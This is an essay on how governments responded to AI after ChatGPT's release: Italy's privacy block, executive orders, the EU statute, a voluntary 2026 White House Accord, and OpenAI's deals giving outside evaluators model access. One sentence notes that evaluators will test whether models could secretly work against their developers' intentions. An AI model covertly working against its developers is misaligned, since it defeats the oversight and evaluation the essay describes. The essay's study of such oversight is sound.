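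Governments that already had suitable powers responded to ChatGPT fastest. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block it about four months after its release, and lifted the block within weeks, once OpenAI had made changes. In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI 11 months after the release, partly under a law on defence production. The EU was writing a new statute, and took a little over a year from the release to reach a deal and much longer to apply the law.

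The quick measures were also easier to undo. This worked well in Italy, where the authority could withdraw its block once the reason for it had gone. In the United States, it let President Trump revoke Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it. A measure that one official can reverse is easy to correct, but its survival depends on who wins the next election.

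### The White House Accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the signatories could agree on it without settling the definitions and penalties that EU and Colorado legislators spent years on.

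OpenAI had begun to act on it within two months. The company signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will get access to material such as unreleased models, training data and source code. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run.

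OpenAI says this work supports its commitments under the accord, but the accord may not have caused it. The company had worked with outside evaluators for years, it was under heavy criticism after the July attack, and California sued it the same week. There will be better evidence of the accord's effect if companies that have had no public scandal give evaluators the same access, and if OpenAI still does so when a report is likely to delay a release.

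METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the July attack, so longer access should at least reduce the time pressure they face when looking for problems. But a voluntary accord doesn't oblige the company to stop a training run while it fixes any that they find.
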